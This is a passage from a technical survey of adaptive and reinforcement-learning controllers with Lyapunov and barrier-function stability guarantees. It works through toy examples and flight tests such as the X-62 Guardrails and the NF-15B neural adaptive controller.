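| Acrobot (two-link pendulum) | 1.52 | 1.409 | 2.015 | 1.545 | 1.279 |

Concurrent learning has to estimate derivatives, so noise hurts it much more than it hurts NODE-CL. With clean data, NODE-CL has a clear advantage only on the pendulum, and neither method learned the acrobot well. On a simulated six-link swimmer, with a 356-weight network, none of the methods Patil tried learned a useful model. These networks are tiny compared with the transformer, so the results do not show that the method would work at that scale.

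The guarantee covers the weights but not the plant. The theorem assumes that the plant's state is bounded, and the simulations used a weak stabilising controller to keep it bounded. Even for the weights, the guarantee adds little when the data lack excitation. In the version that learns from a sliding window of derivative estimates, the guaranteed error without excitation is more than twice the largest permitted weight size, which is roughly what projection ensures by itself. Excitation tightens the bound for NODE-CL.

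## Reinforcement learning combined with Lyapunov guarantees

The controllers in the previous section learn about the plant but still need to be given a reference to follow. Reinforcement learning can find good behaviour from a reward alone, and several lines of research try to combine that flexibility with a Lyapunov proof. The resulting methods differ mainly in which parts keep learning once the real plant is running.

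| Method | What learns on the real plant | What the proof limits | When the guarantee starts | What the designer must have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive loop around a trained policy | a few adaptive parameters | distance from a simulated reference | at once | a nominal model and a policy that keeps it bounded |
| Actor-critic with its weights in V | policy and value estimate | state and weight errors | at once, from suitable starts | excitation, and a region where the networks fit |
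| Lyapunov condition on actions or policies | policy | the state, sometimes only with high probability | at once | a Lyapunov function, and safe actions or a safe first policy |
| Limit on expected cost | policy | an average over runs | at once, if the cost estimates are accurate | a policy that already meets the limit |
| Learned Lyapunov function | nothing | the state under the final policy | after verification | a model, or data to fit one |

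### An adaptive loop around a trained policy

*Integration of adaptive control and reinforcement learning for real-time control and learning* (Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method called AC-RL. Engineers first train a policy π in simulation on a nominal model of the plant. During operation, a computer runs the same simulation alongside the real plant, and an adaptive controller pulls the real state towards the simulated one. The simulated plant and its policy replace the reference model of MRAC.

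For the broom, suppose the actuator has an unknown strength λ. The simulated and the real broom are

x_r' = 3x_r + u_r, with u_r = π(x_r)

x' = 3x + λu

and the controller applies

u = θ̂Φ, with Φ = u_r − 5e and e = x − x_r.

It adds feedback from the error to the policy's input, then scales the sum by an adjustable parameter θ̂. Subtracting the two plants gives

e' = −2e + λ(θ̂ − 1/λ)Φ

This is the familiar error equation, with an ideal parameter of 1/λ. The law θ̂' = −g e Φ cancels the term whose sign is unknown and leaves V' = −2e². If the actuator has lost half its strength and θ̂ starts at 1, the error never exceeds √(0.5/g), or 0.22 for g = 10.

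This bound on e holds for any policy, even one that lets the simulated broom fall. In that case, the real broom stays within 0.22 of the falling simulated one. AC-RL therefore assumes that the policy keeps the simulated state within some radius R₂ whenever it starts within some radius R₁. Annaswamy and colleagues suggest training methods that encourage this, such as PPO with large penalties for leaving a chosen set, but these penalties do not guarantee it.

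The assumption is easier to check than it looks because the policy receives only the simulated state, so a disturbance to the real plant can't give its network inputs unlike those it saw in training. If the simulation is deterministic, engineers can compute the whole reference trajectory from a given initial state in advance. However, only the adaptive loop, not the policy, reacts when the real plant deviates from that trajectory.

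The policy's weights stay frozen throughout. Only θ̂, or a matrix of such parameters in larger problems, is updated online. AC-RL thus provides boundedness while the controller adapts to a changed plant, but it does no reinforcement learning on that plant.

The ordinary adaptive law is enough for the proof above. AC-RL instead uses a high-order tuner, which updates the parameter in two stages:

ξ' = −g e Φ

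θ̂' = −β(θ̂ − ξ)(1 + μΦ²)

The old law now drives an auxiliary parameter ξ, and θ̂ follows it with a lag. The arrangement is related to momentum in machine learning, which carries part of each update over into the next. Because of the lag, the old cancellation is no longer exact. If V also includes a term for the gap between θ̂ and ξ, its derivative is

V' = −2e² + 2λe(θ̂ − ξ)Φ − (λβ/g)(1 + μΦ²)(θ̂ − ξ)²

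The middle term can be positive and grows with Φ, but the factor 1 + μΦ² also makes θ̂ catch up faster as Φ grows. If λ ≤ 1 and μ ≥ g/(2β), V' is never positive.

The tuner is attractive because it is fast. For regression with constant signals, a discrete version gets within ε of the lowest loss in about 1/√ε steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the guarantee for gradient descent is about 1/ε. For ε = 0.0001, that means about 100 steps instead of 10,000. This result does not cover the closed loop, where the signals vary. *AC-RL* (Guha, 2022) presents the tuner as an extension for systems that need it to perform adequately.

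If the plant has an unknown bounded disturbance that the model can't represent, AC-RL adds a leakage term to the tuner. The error then stays bounded, but the guaranteed limit depends on the size of the ideal parameters as well as on the disturbance, as with σ-modification.

### Limits on the input

AC-RL handles saturation with the remedy described earlier, but it also has to estimate the actuator's unknown strength to work out how much of the error comes from saturation. As before, the theorem holds for every initial condition only if the plant is open-loop stable.

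The broom example shows why the policy matters. With |u| ≤ 6 and a healthy actuator, the simulated broom can recover from a tilt of 1.5. If the real actuator has half its strength, the real broom cannot recover from a tilt beyond 1. If the policy swings the simulated broom out to 1.5 and back, the real broom cannot follow that reference without falling, however well the adaptive law works.

The theorem's further claim that the tracking error tends to zero for open-loop stable plants can't be true in general. Let the simulated plant be x_r' = −x_r + u_r and the real one x' = −x + 0.5u, both with inputs of at most 1. If the policy holds u_r = 1, the reference settles at 1, but the real plant cannot settle above 0.5. The proof supports boundedness, but supports convergence only for the part of the error that saturation did not cause.

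### Landing on a moving platform

Annaswamy and colleagues tested AC-RL on a simulated quadrotor that has ten seconds to land on a moving platform. A landing succeeds if the quadrotor is within 5 cm of the platform's height and 25 cm of its centre, moving slowly and tilted by at most 10 degrees. They trained the policy with PPO on the undamaged quadrotor.

In the first test, the mass, arm length and inertia varied by up to 25%. The policy alone succeeded in 48% of trials, and the same policy with the adaptive loop in 82%. Domain randomisation reached 75%. Meta-learning, which trains a network to adjust the policy to new conditions, did best with 88%, but its training had included the same range of variation.

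In the second test, one propeller suddenly lost part of its thrust, and the meta-learner had not trained on this fault:

| Thrust lost | Policy alone | Meta-learning | AC-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 98% | 97% |
| 10% | 74% | 78% | 88% |
| 25% | 34% | 41% | 73% |
| 50% | 14% | 8% | 54% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 27% |

The adaptive loop clearly helps with a fault that was absent from training, but the comparison omits the natural baseline, a policy trained with randomised propeller damage. AC-RL still missed almost half its landings when the propeller had lost half its thrust, so the policy's plan for a healthy aircraft may be poor for a damaged one. The paper acknowledges that the adapted controller is not optimal for the changed plant.

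The theorem does not cover these flights because the adaptive controller used a linear model, while the simulator was nonlinear. Some of the forces the linear model neglects push the quadrotor sideways when it tilts, and the propellers cannot cancel them directly, so the uncertainty is not fully matched. Another version of AC-RL allows some unmatched uncertainty, though its numerical example includes none. This version uses contraction theory to prove that the distance between trajectories shrinks, which requires a suitable measure of distance for every possible parameter estimate.

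### When the control effect changes sign

AC-RL assumes that damage weakens an actuator without reversing it. With the sign wrong, the basic adaptive law sent the broom to infinity in under a second. Extremum seeking avoids this assumption by testing the effect of the input all the time. For a plant x' = 3x + bu with b unknown, its bounded form applies

u = √(αω) cos(ωt + kx²)

which is an oscillation of fixed size whose timing depends on the tilt. When a push moves the broom away from upright, x² rises, the cosine runs ahead and the push ends sooner. A push towards upright lasts longer. For a large frequency ω, the average motion is

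x' = 3x − kαb²x

and since b² is never negative, the sign of b no longer matters. With k = 5, α = 1 and b equal to either 1 or −1, the average tilt obeys x' = −2x.

This strains the actuator. At ω = 400, the input swings between −20 and 20 about 64 times a second, and the broom trembles by about 0.05. Halving the tremble requires quadrupling ω, which doubles the input swing. ω must also be high enough for the plant and the range of starting tilts, and the minimum depends on the unknown dynamics.

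*Improved Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control of Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena, Williams and colleagues, 2025) combines extremum seeking with deep reinforcement learning. On an unstable one-state plant whose control effect kept reversing, the learned policy diverged, while extremum seeking held the state near its target. The paper then applies a hybrid of the two to a simulation of the first 12 metres of a linear accelerator at Los Alamos. A frozen policy sets 22 magnets that focus the beam. When the beam grows wider than 70% of the pipe's allowed radius, a supervisor switches control to extremum seeking, which can start from the policy's last setting.

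In the test, two magnets that the controller could not adjust oscillated, and one also moved up to 15 cm further from its neighbour. The policy alone kept its reward at about 0.8 out of 1 until the changes made conditions very different from those in its training data. The hybrid's reward stayed well above 0.6, and it performed best over the whole run.

The mathematical guarantee covers extremum seeking but not the switching. The supervisor measures the beam's average width along the line, so the beam could touch the pipe in one place while the average stays acceptable. Magnet settings do not grow without bound on their own, so the accelerator tests performance under drift more than it tests boundedness.

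### Actor and critic weights in the Lyapunov function

A policy with frozen weights can't improve on the real plant, but some actor-critic methods from control engineering keep updating the policy while it runs. They include the weights of both the policy (the actor) and the value estimate (the critic) in the Lyapunov function. Kyriakos Vamvoudakis and Frank Lewis published an influential version in 2010. *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control Methods for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (Bhasin, 2011) describes it as synchronous policy iteration because the actor and critic adapt at the same time. The 2010 method needs a model of the plant. Bhasin, working with Warren Dixon, adds a third network that estimates the state's rate of change, so the designer needs to know how the inputs act on the plant but not the rest of the dynamics.

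Take the broom again, x' = 3x + u, with a running cost of 16x² + u². The lowest achievable total cost from a tilt x is 8x², and the optimal policy is u = −8x. The critic estimates the cost as W_c x² and the actor applies u = −W_a x, so both weights should end at 8. The critic learns from the Bellman error, which is the running cost plus the rate of change of the estimated future cost:

δ = [16 + W_a² + 2W_c(3 − W_a)]x²

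For a correct estimate this is zero, because the remaining cost falls exactly as fast as the plant incurs it.

The Lyapunov function combines the optimal cost with the weight errors:

V = 8x² + (W_c − 8)²/(2g_c) + (W_a − 8)²/(2g_a)

Under the actor's policy, the first term changes at the rate

−80x² − 16(W_a − 8)x²

and the second part of this has an unknown sign. MRAC would cancel it with the law W_a' = 16g_a x². But that law only ever raises the gain, with no regard to the cost of the inputs, so it would not find the optimal policy. The actor and critic have to follow the Bellman error instead, and the proof must outweigh the awkward term without cancelling it.

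To outweigh it, the proof relies on the weight errors shrinking. If the critic moves towards the right value and the actor follows the critic, the derivative has the form

V' ≤ −80x² + 16|W_a − 8|x² − c[(W_a − 8)² + (W_c − 8)²] + M

where M collects approximation errors. For |x| ≤ X, the negative terms outweigh the awkward one if c is greater than 0.8X². V then falls whenever the state or the weight errors are large compared with M, so all of them are uniformly ultimately bounded.

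The boundedness proof requires c to be positive, and c depends on the data. The critic's weight enters the Bellman error multiplied by 2(3 − W_a)x². As the broom comes upright, this factor goes to zero and the critic stops learning. The proof therefore relies on persistent excitation, which MRAC needs only to find the right parameters. Designers usually provide it by adding a probing signal to the input, and Bhasin does so for the first 3 seconds of one simulation and the first 25 seconds of another.

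The starting policy also matters. With W_a = 2, the feedback is too weak to hold the broom up, so the policy's true cost is infinite, yet the Bellman error is zero at a negative cost, W_c = −10. If both weights start at 2, a gradient step on δ² lowers W_c, and an actor that follows it weakens the feedback further. With W_a = 4, the feedback stabilises the broom and the Bellman error is zero at W_c = 16. Setting W_a to 16 and repeating the process gives W_c = 10.5, then 8.4, and so on towards 8.

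Vamvoudakis and Lewis added terms to the actor's update to ensure stability. Proofs of this kind hold only while the state stays in the region where the networks approximate the optimal cost and policy well. Probing disturbs the plant, which makes it harder to keep the state there. As with DMRAC, a designer could complete the proof by using V to show that the state stays in the region. But here V contains the optimal cost, which the controller has yet to learn, so the size of the bound is hard to calculate before the controller runs.

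Rushikesh Kamalapurkar, Dixon and colleagues later reduced the need for probing by using a learned model of the plant to evaluate the Bellman error at states the plant is not visiting. The critic can then learn from a simulated tilt of 1, where the factor 2(3 − W_a)x² is far from zero, while the broom stands upright. The model itself must still be learned from informative data.

Bhasin also develops a less ambitious design in which a robust feedback term, similar to the sign function of the previous section, drives the tracking error to zero. The critic only helps to tune the actor, which approximates the plant's dynamics. This design is attractive for a machine that must not fail, because boundedness does not depend on the critic being accurate.

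### Actions that all lower the energy

In the proofs so far, the guarantee depends on a particular learning rule. Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead restrict the agent's actions and allow any learning algorithm. They require every available action to lower a Lyapunov function L by at least some amount Δ, unless the action brings the plant into the target set. The plant then reaches the target within L/Δ steps, rounded up, even if the agent chooses actions at random.

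For the broom, the designer could allow any input that satisfies xu ≤ −4x². At a tilt of 0.5, the agent may choose any push of at least 2 towards upright. With V = x²/2,

V' = 3x² + xu ≤ −x²

for every permitted choice, so exploration can do no harm.

Perkins and Barto demonstrated this on a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly, so the agent has to swing it back and forth to build up energy. Pushing in the direction of motion always adds energy, so they gave one agent two controllers that both do this, one at full strength and one at half. Another agent, which had no such guarantee, could choose between constant pushes in either direction and a conventional balancing controller. Each agent learned over 20,000 attempts, in 25 separate runs.

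In the first ten tests, the restricted agent always succeeded and took 25 seconds on average. The unrestricted agent succeeded in half of them and averaged 584 seconds, counting each failure as 900 seconds. The restricted agent's longest test in the whole experiment took 35 seconds.

After learning, the unrestricted agent became the faster of the two, needing 18.7 seconds compared with 21.0 for the restricted one. The fastest way up includes braking hard near the end of each swing to turn round sooner. This briefly lowers the energy, which the restriction forbids. For an expensive machine, taking 12% longer would usually be acceptable if it meant never failing during learning.

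A third agent could choose between the energy-raising controllers and the constant pushes. It explored at random 10% of the time, so it was certain to eventually pick enough energy-raising actions in a row, and it always reached the goal during learning. In tests, with exploration switched off, it sometimes repeated a useless push until time ran out. The guarantee therefore held during learning but not for the learned policy, which is unusual.

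This approach gives the clearest guarantee, but the guarantee depends on how accurately the designer knows the plant. If the broom's coefficient is 4.5 instead of 3, the rule xu ≤ −4x² allows inputs that make V increase.

### Growing a verified region

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) let the agent acquire that knowledge during learning. The agent starts with a policy known to work in a small region and enlarges the region using data it collects there.

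The next state of the deterministic, discrete-time plant is the prediction of a known model plus an unknown correction. The agent learns this correction with a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted next state and an uncertainty for every state and input. The method assumes that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state lies within the uncertainty bounds for all states and inputs at all times. It also assumes that the dynamics and the policy are Lipschitz continuous and that a Lyapunov function v is given.

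A level set of v contains all the states where v is at most c. If the policy lowers v throughout such a set, the state can't leave it and converges to the target. The agent therefore checks the worst case at every point of a grid and demands an extra margin that covers the states between the points. The largest level set that passes is the verified region. At each round the agent

1. improves the policy and finds the largest region that passes the check,
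2. lists the states and inputs from which even the worst-case next state is still in that region,
3. tries the one about which its model is least certain, and
4. updates the model with the result.

An exploratory input may raise v as long as the next state stays in the region, from which the verified policy can bring the plant back.

A simplified broom shows the region growing. Sample it ten times a second, limit the input to |u| ≤ 6, and use the policy u = −5x, capped at that limit. Where the cap does not apply, the nominal model multiplies the tilt by 0.767 at each step. Suppose an unknown force depends on the tilt, and the agent has exact measurements for tilts up to 0.2. Beyond its outermost measurement, the prediction may be wrong by 0.4 times the extra distance. The worst-case next tilt is then smaller than the present one as long as

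0.767|x| + 0.4(|x| − 0.2) < |x|

which holds for |x| below 0.48. The agent pushes the broom out to that edge on either side and measures there. If the results match the model, the same calculation with 0.48 in place of 0.2 extends the region to 1.15. After that the actuator reaches its limit and progress slows:

| Outermost measurement | Verified region |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 0.48 | 1.15 |
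| 1.15 | 1.55 |
| 1.55 | 1.76 |
| 1.76 | 1.87 |

The region keeps approaching 2, the true point of no return, but never passes it, so the agent can learn where falling begins without falling over. This is the main advance over the learned reset policies described earlier, which had to fail before they could detect danger.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, under stronger assumptions on the unknown correction, the agent safely explores everything that a better-informed agent could certify from the same start, up to a chosen accuracy. They tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum that falls if it leans too far for its motor to bring it back upright. The known model had too low a mass and no friction. The agent trained a neural network policy with two layers of 32 neurons. After 50 measurements the verified region had grown considerably, and the pendulum had never fallen.

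The practical version drops the exploration guarantee. It also sets the width of the uncertainty with a fixed factor of 2 instead of the theoretical value, which is very cautious. The check then holds with high probability at each state separately, but not at all states together, so the joint guarantee does not strictly apply to the experiment.

The larger obstacle is the size of the grid. With 100 points per state variable, a pendulum needs 10,000 points and a quadrotor with 12 state variables needs 10²⁴. The agent can keep using its old policy while it verifies a new one, but no computer can check a grid that large. Using a finer grid only where the margin is small would help. The method also assumes that the plant has no random disturbance, so allowing for gusts of wind would need a further margin.

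### A limit on expected cost

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also use a Lyapunov function to keep an agent safe during training, but they define safety as keeping the expected total of a safety cost within a budget. The agent incurs this cost, d(x), at each step, separately from the reward. Such problems are called constrained Markov decision processes.

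The difficulty is that the budget applies to a whole run, while the agent chooses one action at a time. A Lyapunov function L turns the budget into a condition at each state:

d(x) + E[L(next state)] ≤ L(x)

Summing this condition along a run cancels the intermediate values of L, so the expected total cost is at most L at the starting state. If that value is within the budget, then every policy that meets the condition in every state is also within the budget. For a known plant with finitely many actions, the condition is linear in the action probabilities, so it is easy to enforce at each update. The agent needs an initial policy that is within the budget to construct L.

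A policy can satisfy such a budget and still let the plant's state diverge. Suppose a run lasts 50 steps, the safety cost is 1 for every step with a tilt above 1, and the budget is 1. A policy that keeps the broom upright in 98% of runs and drops it immediately in the other 2% has an expected cost of at most 0.02 × 50 = 1. It meets the budget, but in about 20 of every 1,000 training runs the tilt would grow as far as physics allows.

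A cost that grows with the state would give a probabilistic bound through the inequality described earlier for expected returns. Without such a cost, the method only limits how often or how long something bad happens. That is acceptable for a delivery robot that may occasionally block a corridor, but not for an aircraft. Schoellig and colleagues therefore list these constraints as soft.

Even the limit on the average depends on the agent's estimates. When neural networks estimate the costs and L, an error can lead the algorithm to accept a policy that exceeds the budget. The 2018 algorithms also rely on value functions, which makes them awkward to use with continuous inputs, and most control inputs are continuous. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) addresses this problem.

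### Learning the Lyapunov function too

Most of these methods require a known Lyapunov function, which is hard to find for a nonlinear plant. Recent work jointly trains two neural networks, one as the Lyapunov function and the other as the controller.

In *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, Pauli and Barreau (2026) learn a controller and a control Lyapunov function V together for plants with known dynamics. The structure of their network guarantees that, for any weights, V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and unbounded far away. Training therefore only has to make V fall over time, so it samples states and penalises the controller wherever V does not fall fast enough. The controller also includes a linear feedback term that dominates near the target, which keeps the target locally stable throughout training, though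 the size of the stable region depends on the weights.

Stability from every initial state requires the remaining violations to be small enough at all states outside the local region, and this must be verified after training. Pauli and Barreau checked random points numerically in two test problems, each with two state variables, and found that V could be made to decrease at every point they checked. They rightly say that this is not a formal certificate, since a violation could lie between the points.

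Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, complete that step for a bounded region. They assume that the unknown dynamics are a weighted sum of known functions, as in MRAC, and calculate the weights from recorded data. After training the controller and V, they use a solver that searches for a counterexample and can prove that none exists. Such solvers work poorly very close to the target, where V and its rate of change are both nearly zero, so they cover a small ball around it with a separate calculation using the linearised plant. The controller's last layer keeps its output within the input limits by construction.

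Such a certificate is as strong as a classical Lyapunov proof within its region, and it covers a neural network. But it applies only to the finished controller. If the plant changes, engineers need new data, new training and a new proof, and the old certificate does not cover the changed plant in the meantime. To record informative data from an open-loop unstable plant, engineers must also excite it without letting its state diverge. Except in very short experiments, this requires a controller that already keeps the plant bounded.

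## Is a bounded system a safe system?

A bound on the state makes a machine safe only if that bound lies within the machine's limits, and the bounds that engineers can prove for a learning controller are often wide.

### A guaranteed error of 54 degrees

Joshi and Chowdhary give enough detail about their simulated quadrotor to work out a bound for its roll axis. Their reference model has a natural frequency of 4 radians per second and a damping ratio of 0.5. With the roll angle and the roll rate as the two states, the model matrix and the input vector are

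A_m = [0 1; −16 −4], b = [0; 1]

If Q is the identity matrix, the Lyapunov equation gives

P ≈ [2.25 0.031; 0.031 0.133]

Suppose the network's model error is at most 0.1 rad/s². By the published formula, 2λ_max(P)ε̄/λ_min(Q), V then falls whenever the error vector is longer than 0.45, which would be 26 degrees if the error were all in roll angle. But the formula comes from an error equation that leaves out b, so it allows for model error that directly changes the roll angle, whereas a real torque changes the roll rate first. Keeping b in the analysis replaces λ_max(P) with the length of Pb, which is 0.136, and lowers the threshold to 0.027, or about 1.6 degrees.

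However, neither radius is the largest error that can occur. V also contains the weight error, and energy can pass from the weights to the tracking error. Take

V = eᵀPe + w²/g

where w is the length of the weight error and g = 0.5 is the learning rate in the simulation. (The paper's own V halves the second term, which leaves part of the unwanted cross-term uncancelled.) Let projection keep w at or below 1. The quadrotor can start with no tracking error and still have V = 2. Since V can rise only inside the small radius, it never exceeds about 2.002. The smallest eigenvalue of P is 0.132, so

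|e| ≤ √(2.002/0.132) ≈ 3.9

Nearly all of this is roll rate. For the roll angle alone, the same inequality gives a limit of 0.94 radians, or 54 degrees. At that tilt, a quadrotor needs 1.7 times its hovering thrust to hold its height. The landing test for AC-RL in the previous section allowed a tilt of up to 10 degrees. To guarantee a roll error below 10 degrees, g would have to be about 15, thirty times the value in the simulation. A larger g also causes faster oscillation.

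Observed errors are usually far smaller, because the proof covers the worst possible feature signals. The roll error would come close to the bound only if the weight error turned into roll motion before the feedback could remove any energy, which would require enormous features. If the features have length 1 and stay constant, the unknown push is 1 rad/s². The roll error then peaks at 4.2 degrees and settles near 3.6, even before the weights adapt. If the total unmodelled push never exceeds 1.1 rad/s², the stable error equation alone keeps the roll error below 5.5 degrees, whatever the pattern of the push.

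So a designer who can limit the features gets a much better bound, at least for small features. The last hidden layer in the simulation has 100 neurons with outputs between −1 and 1, so its feature vector could have a norm as large as 10, which loosens the better bound to about 50 degrees. The simulated quadrotor presumably never came near 50 degrees, but the theorem does not rule it out.

### Choosing the limit first

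A different kind of proof starts from the safety limit. A set of states is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it. The sublevel sets of a Lyapunov function V are forward invariant when V never increases along trajectories, but V determines their shape. In safety work, the designer chooses the set, such as all altitudes above a floor, and then looks for a controller that makes it forward invariant.

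Taylor and Ames (2019), in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, set out the standard tool. Let h(x) be positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Then h is a control barrier function if, at every state in the set, some permitted input satisfies

h' ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The state may approach the edge, but more and more slowly, and on the edge itself h can't fall any further. This is less restrictive than requiring every input to lower a Lyapunov function.

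For the broom x' = 3x + u, suppose the tilt must stay below 1. With h = 1 − x and α(h) = 2h, the condition becomes

u ≤ 2 − 5x

An upright broom may receive a push of up to 2 towards the limit. At a tilt of 0.5 the controller has to push back with at least 0.5, and at a tilt of 1 with at least 3. A safety filter applies this rule to a learner: it passes on any input that satisfies the condition and replaces any other with the nearest one that does. The learner can be a deep network with random weights. (A second barrier would cover the other side.)

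Whether h qualifies depends on the input limits. It does with |u| ≤ 6, but with |u| ≤ 1 no permitted input can hold the broom at a tilt of 1, so the designer has to choose a smaller set.

The filter also depends on the plant's coefficient, which is unknown in adaptive control. If the true coefficient is 4, a learner that always pushes as far as the filter allows drives the broom past the limit. With |u| ≤ 6, the tilt then passes 1.5, beyond which no allowed input can bring the broom back, and it falls.

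### Barriers that adapt

Estimating the coefficient with an adaptive law and using the estimate in the filter is not enough by itself to guarantee safety. Taylor and Ames point out that adaptive stability proofs allow the state to grow large temporarily as long as the parameter error shrinks, which is how the quadrotor could reach 54 degrees. Safety requires the state to stay inside the safe set the whole time, so they make a stronger assumption about the initial parameter error.

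The broom shows what this assumption does. Let a be the unknown coefficient and â its estimate, and let the limit be |x| ≤ 1. Subtract the parameter error from the barrier:

H = 1 − x² − (â − a)²/(2g)

H' = −2x(âx + u) + (â − a)(2x² − â'/g)

The adaptive law â' = 2gx² cancels the last term, whose sign is unknown. Any input with xu ≤ −âx² then gives H' ≥ 0. If H starts nonnegative, it stays nonnegative, so x² can't exceed 1.

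Safety therefore depends on the starting value of H. With an initial tilt of 0.5, an estimate of 0 and a true coefficient of 3, H starts at or above zero only if g is at least 6. With g = 6 and u = −âx, the tilt rises to exactly 1 and then falls. With g = 3, it reaches 1.32. MRAC would keep the state bounded for any positive g and any initial error, but here the designer needs a bound on the initial parameter error before switching the controller on, and a gain large enough for that bound.

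This version is also conservative. The condition xu ≤ −âx² applies at every tilt, so the controller must resist even harmless motion near upright. Because â can only rise, the controller becomes more conservative over time, whether or not the plant requires it.

Later designs try to restrict the system less. In *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)*, Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy (2025) combine adaptive control with barrier functions for plants with matched uncertainty and fully measured states. They prove that the system is stable and meets its control objective and safety limits with almost no unnecessary caution. They place no excitation condition on the command.

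*Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) derives its adaptive law from one energy function that contains a logarithmic barrier, a Lyapunov function and the parameter error. The paper proves that the safe set is forward invariant and that all signals are uniformly ultimately bounded, again without requiring excitation. The method uses a measurement of the state's rate of change, an awkward quantity that concurrent learning also needs, although the proof allows for bounded errors in the measurement.

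When actuators are damaged, the effect of the control inputs also becomes uncertain. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) handles uncertain actuation and input limits together. Its controller uses estimated parameters to predict where the plant would go under a backup controller, and tightens the safety condition using a guaranteed bound on the estimation error. Engineers must certify the backup controller beforehand, which seems reasonable for an aircraft with a conventional autopilot but much less so for a plant that nobody yet knows how to stabilise.

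All three methods treat the uncertainty as unknown parameters in an otherwise known model. A deep network's approximation error would need an extra margin, and the designer would have to know its size.

### A fighter held inside its limits

Barrier functions have already been used in flight on a full-size fighter, though without adaptation. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the Guardrails system on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. The onboard computer repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft immediately began a level 180-degree turn. The current state counts as safe if the aircraft would stay within all its limits during the turn, and h is the smallest margin along the predicted path.

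Guardrails then mixes the pilot's command with the turn command:

u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

where β is a positive constant. Far from every limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. At h = 0, the backup manoeuvre has full control.

In September 2024, a pilot deliberately flew at the limits over five flights and 14 test points. Guardrails kept the aircraft from crossing the altitude floor of 18,700 feet, the ceiling of 22,700 feet and the virtual fence. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, however, the load factor overshot its 4 g limit by a fraction of a g. Guardrails had limited the command to 4 g, relying on a model in which the load factor follows the command without overshooting.

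This matters little at 4 g, and Singletary and colleagues suggest a small extra margin or a better actuator model. But it shows that forward invariance is a property of the model, which also leaves out wind and treats the aircraft as a point mass. The aircraft stayed within its limits near the altitude floor but bobbed gently as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the backup, so a safe set does not guarantee good handling.

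### Neural adaptation on the NF-15B

NASA has tested the other half of the combination, a neural network that adapts in flight. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports tests on a modified F-15B with canards, small wings ahead of the main wings. In normal flight, the canards move with the angle of attack, which leaves the aircraft neutrally stable. The team multiplied this response by a factor, and the aircraft became less stable as the factor became more negative.

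The network was shallow, essentially a weighted sum of its inputs, and was added to a conventional controller with a reference model. It used three of the repairs described earlier: e-modification, dead zones and fixed limits on the weights.

To measure how close the loop was to instability, the team used stability margins. The gain margin here is how much the loop's gain can fall before the aircraft becomes unstable. The phase margin, divided by the frequency at which the loop's gain crosses one, gives the extra delay that the loop can tolerate. Converted in this way, Bosworth's flight measurements are:

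| Canard multiplier | Tolerated fall in gain, fixed controller | Tolerated fall in gain, adaptive | Tolerated extra delay, fixed controller | Tolerated extra delay, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 46% | 52% | 0.24 s | 0.21 s |
| −1.00 | 30% | 53% | 0.24 s | 0.20 s |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 0.21 s | 0.22 s |
| −1.50 | 18% | 44% | 0.15 s | 0.21 s |
| −1.75 | 7% | not flown | 0.12 s | not flown |

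Adaptation restored the loop's tolerance to lost gain, but it greatly improved the tolerance to delay only at −1.50. For the two mildest changes, the adaptive loop tolerated slightly less delay than the fixed one, because adaptation had raised the loop's gain and made it faster.

The weights did not settle, especially after the larger changes. At −1.50 the pilot repeated a test, moving the stick back and forth at increasing frequency, and one weight reached its limit. The aircraft followed its reference model more closely than before, but its gain had risen again, which reduced the safety margin at high frequencies. Bosworth warns that continued growth could eventually excite the aircraft's structure. The adaptive law could not detect the reduced margin because it received only the tracking error.

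These flights are good evidence that online adaptation can recover lost stability margin on a real aircraft. They are weaker evidence that it can save an aircraft that would be unstable without it, because the aircraft remained barely stable without adaptation even at the −1.75 setting, and the report contains no adaptive flight at that setting.

### Margins for a loop that keeps changing

Bosworth could calculate margins only by holding the weights at their average values during each test. Gain and phase margins are defined for constant linear loops, and an adaptive loop is nonlinear and changes over time.

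The adaptive broom's delay margin depends on its history, even when the plant and the adaptive law are the same. With a command of zero, the final gain depended on the initial tilt. When that gain is frozen, the loop tolerates about 0.20 seconds of extra delay after a start at a tilt of 0.1, and 0.17 after a start at a tilt of 1.

This is a practical obstacle to certification, since engineers usually have to demonstrate specified margins. In *Robust Optimal Adaptive Control Method with Large Adaptive Gain*, Nguyen wrote in 2009 that no standard tool existed for analysing the stability margins of nonlinear adaptive control, and called this a barrier to certifying it for safety-critical systems. Researchers have since derived margins for particular designs, as in the MIT work mentioned earlier, but a margin for one class of linear plants does not yet give authorities an accepted test that they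 could apply to every adaptive autopilot.

### An AI agent in a standard F-16

The best-known recent flights avoid the problem by using agents that learned elsewhere. In July 2026, an AI agent flew one of the F-16s that the US Air Force and DARPA, the US military's research agency, had converted under a programme called VENOM. DARPA (2026) describes a switch that lets the pilot move between human and AI control. On the first such flight, according to Aerospace America, the pilot took off, handed control to the agent and took it back to land.

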